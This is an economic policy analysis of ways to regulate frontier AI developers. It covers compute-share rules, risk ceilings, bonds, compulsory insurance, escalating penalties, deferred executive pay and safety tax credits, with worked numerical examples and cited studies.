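*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) simulates a laboratory that divides a growing stock of computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. The simulation starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. Without regulation, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody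 has measured either.

Gan compares six rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The third rule in the table causes no delay, and each of the others delays development by up to a year. A negative number means the rule makes a catastrophe more likely.

| Rule | Cut in the chance of catastrophe, main scenario | Range across ten scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing for safety research and customers | 59 points | 15 to 71 |
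| Year-long pause in capability research, with its computing moved to safety | 55 points | 21 to 68 |
| Extra safety research, using computing taken from customers | 29 points | 7 to 44 |
| Year-long pause with all computing serving customers | 12 points | 6 to 17 |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 10 points | −24 to 74 |
| Capability research limited to older models | 7 points | −12 to 36 |

Rules that shift computing power to safety research early are the most reliable, because what the laboratory learns makes every later model safer. Delays late in development can backfire by keeping the laboratory working longer with models that are already dangerous. The risk ceiling can backfire in the same way when safety research is weak, because the laboratory has to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that the lower monthly risk adds up to a higher total over many more months.

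The timing of safety computing affects risk even when customers give up the same amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, compares two schedules that take all the extra safety computing from customers, who lose the equivalent of about two months of service under either. A constant safety share of 15 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Starting with more than a third of all computing, then tapering off, lowers it to 51 percent. A developer that discounts heavily would be unlikely to choose the second schedule for itself, since it would lose revenue first and gain safety later.

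Gan also works out what a regulator can honestly promise. Suppose it promises that the monthly risk will never exceed about 5 percent, and that no advance will come more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the danger would have to be halved 5.8 times to meet the limit. If the laboratory put all its computing into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. The total would be about 17 months, which is within the 30 months available (the original 18 plus the year of delay).

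The 2.9 months is a guess about how productive safety research is. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, even 30 months is too short, and no rule can keep both promises. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, Gan finds a plan that keeps both. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late, using the extra computing gained in the meantime for more safety work. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent or less, but customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could afford. Gan does not determine whether both promises can be kept between 57 and 69 percent.

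If a regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, it therefore has to choose between fixing the shares of computing, which keeps advances on schedule but leaves the risk uncertain, and fixing the risk, which leaves the schedule uncertain. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the risk ceiling delays development by 25 months instead of 12.

Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys and that safety research on early models also protects later ones. If half the knowledge from that early research is lost, the 30-month plan requires safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because they would slow development without making it safer. A regulator would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and a short-sighted developer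 would have a strong incentive to blur the distinction.

### Bonds

With a bond, the developer deposits money before release and gets it back later if investigators find no violation. The regulator already holds the money, so the developer can't escape the penalty by going bankrupt.

A bond does less to offset a developer's impatience than it may seem to, because the developer pays the deposit upfront whether or not it later complies. Its incentive to comply is the refund, which may be years away.

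In the earlier example, a developer gained $100 million by skipping a test and had a 50 percent chance of being fined $400 million five years later. The next table replaces that fine with a $400 million bond that earns 3 percent interest.

| Firm discounts at | Cost of tying up the money, even for a firm that complies | Expected loss from violating, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0 | $200 million |
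| 15% | $169 million | $115 million |
| 30% | $275 million | $62 million |

The firm that discounts at 15 percent now complies, but only because of the interest. The firm that discounts at 30 percent still violates the standard, even though the bond costs it the most. A myopic firm would treat the whole deposit as a fee for release and ignore the standard.

The regulator can fix this by basing the deposit on what the developer has already done. If a developer must deposit $400 million without a passed test but only $100 million with one, passing saves it $300 million immediately. A quick refund would also help, but only for violations that investigators can find quickly.

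### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can turn a distant loss into a yearly bill. If an insurer covers $5 billion of damage and safeguards cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, the break-even premium falls from $100 million to $50 million. Even a short-sighted developer would then pay up to $50 million a year for the safeguards, provided the insurer checks them before setting the price. The insurer itself has to take future losses seriously, since it collects premiums today against claims that may come much later.

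Texas provides a real-world test with its small oil and gas producers, which could leave others to pay for environmental damage by going bankrupt. A 2001 law made them buy private insurance against damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a producer's ability to pay environmental costs and on its safety history.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found from the state's records that small producers' environmental performance improved substantially and that they produced less. Larger producers with better environmental records took over most of the production that small producers gave up. Some high-cost production also stopped, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

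This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can change behaviour when bankruptcy would otherwise limit a firm's losses. It is weaker evidence that insurance corrects for impatience, because a patient driller with few assets would have had the same reason to neglect the damage. Insurers could also base their prices on past operations, whereas an insurer covering the most capable AI models would have very few accidents to learn from, and none of the worst kind.

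Insurance can also make firms more careless, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information.

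Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them. For frontier AI, he recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks. A single specialist would insure the few leading developers, ideally as a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. This insurer would have no competitors trying to win business with looser safety requirements. He would also bar developers from meeting the mandate through their own insurance subsidiaries, which would leave the risk inside the company.

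Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might benefit from a mandate, although it didn't fund the research. His plan is also limited by how much insurers can pay. If Anthropic is right that a catastrophe could exceed the whole industry's capacity, premiums would reflect only the insured part of the loss. A $5 billion policy could still pay for inspections that reduce the chance of a $500 billion disaster, but the developer would have less reason to invest in safeguards than the full danger justifies.

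### Penalties that escalate

Many regulators treat repeat offenders more harshly. Blundell and colleagues cite Harrington (1988) and other economists for the theory that this can be more effective than treating every violation alike.

Suppose a regulator keeps two lists. It audits 10 percent of firms in good standing each year and moves violators to a watch list without fining them. It audits 20 percent of firms on the watch list, fines violators $100 million and returns compliant firms to good standing. Complying costs $25 million a year.

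A firm on the watch list expects to pay $20 million this year if it violates, which is less than the cost of complying. But if it complies, it has a 20 percent chance of returning to good standing, where it can violate without a fine. At a discount rate of 15 percent, being in good standing is worth about $64 million more to the firm than being on the watch list. A 20 percent chance of gaining that next year is worth $11 million today, so the firm complies. Any firm with a discount rate below 70 percent would do the same.

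The firm is on the watch list, and therefore complies, about a third of the time. If the regulator spread the same number of audits evenly, the expected fine would be $13 million and the firm would never comply. The watch list is an improvement, but it might be acceptable only for minor duties, because the firm still violates in two years out of three.

US air pollution rules work on a similar principle. Blundell and colleagues describe a large Texas refinery where a wrongly closed valve caused a leak in 2011. The authorities classed the plant as a "high priority violator", which brought closer scrutiny. After another release in 2012, they doubled the fine because of that status. The plant returned to normal treatment in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

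*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of escalation by modelling how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. Its data include more than 2.5 million quarterly records of industrial plants over seven years. It estimates that, without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher for the same total fines, while keeping damage at its current level would require 519 percent more in fines.

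In an appendix, Blundell and colleagues explain the saving with a two-period example. If the regulator fines every violation, it penalizes plants that haven't yet had time to fix the problem. It can instead fine only plants that fail to invest after a violation. The threat makes plants invest, so the regulator never has to collect the fine.

The example gives the second period the same weight as the first. The main estimates also assume that plants weigh future fines against the cost of investing, so they can't show how a myopic plant would behave. The threat of being put on the watch list doesn't deter a myopic firm in good standing, but once the firm is on the list, a high enough current fine can make it comply.

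Escalation also works only if small violations come before large ones. That assumption is reasonable for refinery leaks. For AI, it fits missed reports and skipped tests much better than a loss of control, where the first serious violation could do irreversible damage. New York escalates mildly by setting a higher maximum penalty for later violations, but even that maximum is tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue.

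### Deferred executive pay

A company can make its managers give more weight to future penalties by withholding part of their pay for several years and cancelling it if a violation is discovered. The earlier manager, who discounted at 3 percent and had a 20 percent chance of leaving each year, gives a company fine due in five years only 28 percent of its face value. Deferred pay due at the same time counts for 86 percent, because the manager can still lose it after leaving.

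Suppose the manager would earn a $2 million bonus by skipping a test to release a model on time, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone discovers the skipped test within five years. If discovery would forfeit $10 million of deferred pay, the expected loss is worth $4.3 million today, so the manager runs the test. A manager who discounts personal income at 30 percent would value the loss at $1.3 million and skip the test. A myopic manager would treat deferral as a pay cut and probably ask for a higher salary.

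Deferred pay works on managers who neglect the future because they expect to leave, but not on those who are impatient for their own money. It would probably affect department heads more than founders, whose shares may be worth far more than any bonus. Trout includes managers' focus on short-term profits among the problems insurers can address, and an insurer could make deferred pay a condition of cover.

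### Paying for safety now

Governments can also reward safety work soon after a company does it. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes rewards including tax credits for safety research, tax reductions for customers who buy certified AI systems, priority in government purchasing, and public awards. He also argues that politicians who reject new restrictions on AI companies might accept these rewards.

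Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the law changed what they spent it on, and regulators approved hundreds of treatments in the following decades. Arbel thinks AI companies also have the resources but don't direct enough of them to safety. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave it 1 to 2 percent.

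A partial tax credit may not persuade a short-sighted firm to do safety work. If the work costs $25 million and brings in no revenue this year, a 30 percent credit reduces the cost to $17.5 million, and the firm still won't do it. A tax credit is also worth nothing this year to a company with no taxable profit, unless the government pays it in cash.

The customer credit should work better because it affects current sales. Arbel suggests cutting the price of certified systems by perhaps 10 percent. Customers of a developer with $20 billion in revenue would save up to $2 billion a year, so losing certification would immediately make its products less competitive. Taxpayers would pay for the credit, and the certificate would have to measure safety well.

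Arbel acknowledges that companies might claim the research credit for work that mainly makes their models more capable. He argues that diverting a modest subsidy to capability research would be irrational, since companies already spend so much on it and would risk their reputations. But a company could collect the credit by relabeling capability research it was already doing, so the scheme depends heavily on the auditors he also recommends.

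Arbel reports that workplaces in a US safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. This is weaker evidence for awards than it appears. The programme admits only workplaces that meet its standards, so they may have been safer before they joined.

### Objections and replies

Requiring approval will sometimes keep a safe product off the market. In the test from an earlier section, 80 percent of safe models and 10 percent of dangerous ones passed. Suppose a safe model is worth $100 million to society, a dangerous one costs it $900 million, and one model in five is dangerous. Releasing every model loses an average of $100 million per model. Requiring the test gains an average of $46 million per model, even after losing $16 million from safe models that fail. But if fewer than about 2.4 percent of models were dangerous, requiring the test would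 be worse than releasing everything. This is a reason to require it only for the riskiest models, which fits Guerreiro and colleagues' finding that the regulator should step in only when uncertainty about harm is high.

Slow approval is a bigger worry for an industry that releases models every few weeks. If reviews took four weeks, assessors would have been working on two or three Google models at any time this autumn. A regulator could review only models that are much more capable than the last approved one, and let the developer earn money from a limited trial during the review. It could also set itself a deadline, but approving models automatically after the deadline would be a mistake, because developers could gain by submitting complicated applications to an understaffed agency.

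Large companies can also bear the cost of approval, bonds and insurance more easily than small ones. In Texas, production did move to larger firms, which was partly a benefit because those firms had better environmental records. There is less reason to expect that benefit in AI, where the largest developers have been responsible for some of the most serious recent incidents. A mutual insurer owned by the leading developers might also set terms that kept new rivals out. Capability thresholds would spare most small companies, and the government could require the insurer to accept any developer that met published conditions.

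Few people can assess frontier models, and most of them could earn more at the companies they would be assessing. Guerreiro and colleagues think approval would need large public investment in computing and expertise. Fees from developers could pay for it, provided the assessor gets the same fee whether the model passes or fails. Insurers could also hire experts, but they would be competing for the same few people. Until there are enough assessors, a regulator would do better to test a few models thoroughly than to approve many based on paperwork.

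Moving abroad wouldn't help developers avoid a rule that applies to every model sold in a country, wherever they built it. Arbel points out that Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. An AI developer would probably redesign its models to keep its American or European customers.

A country can keep unsafe products out of its market by controlling sales, but this has no effect on a model that a developer keeps for its own use in another country. An accident there could still do harm everywhere. Guerreiro and colleagues consider international cooperation essential for harm that crosses borders.
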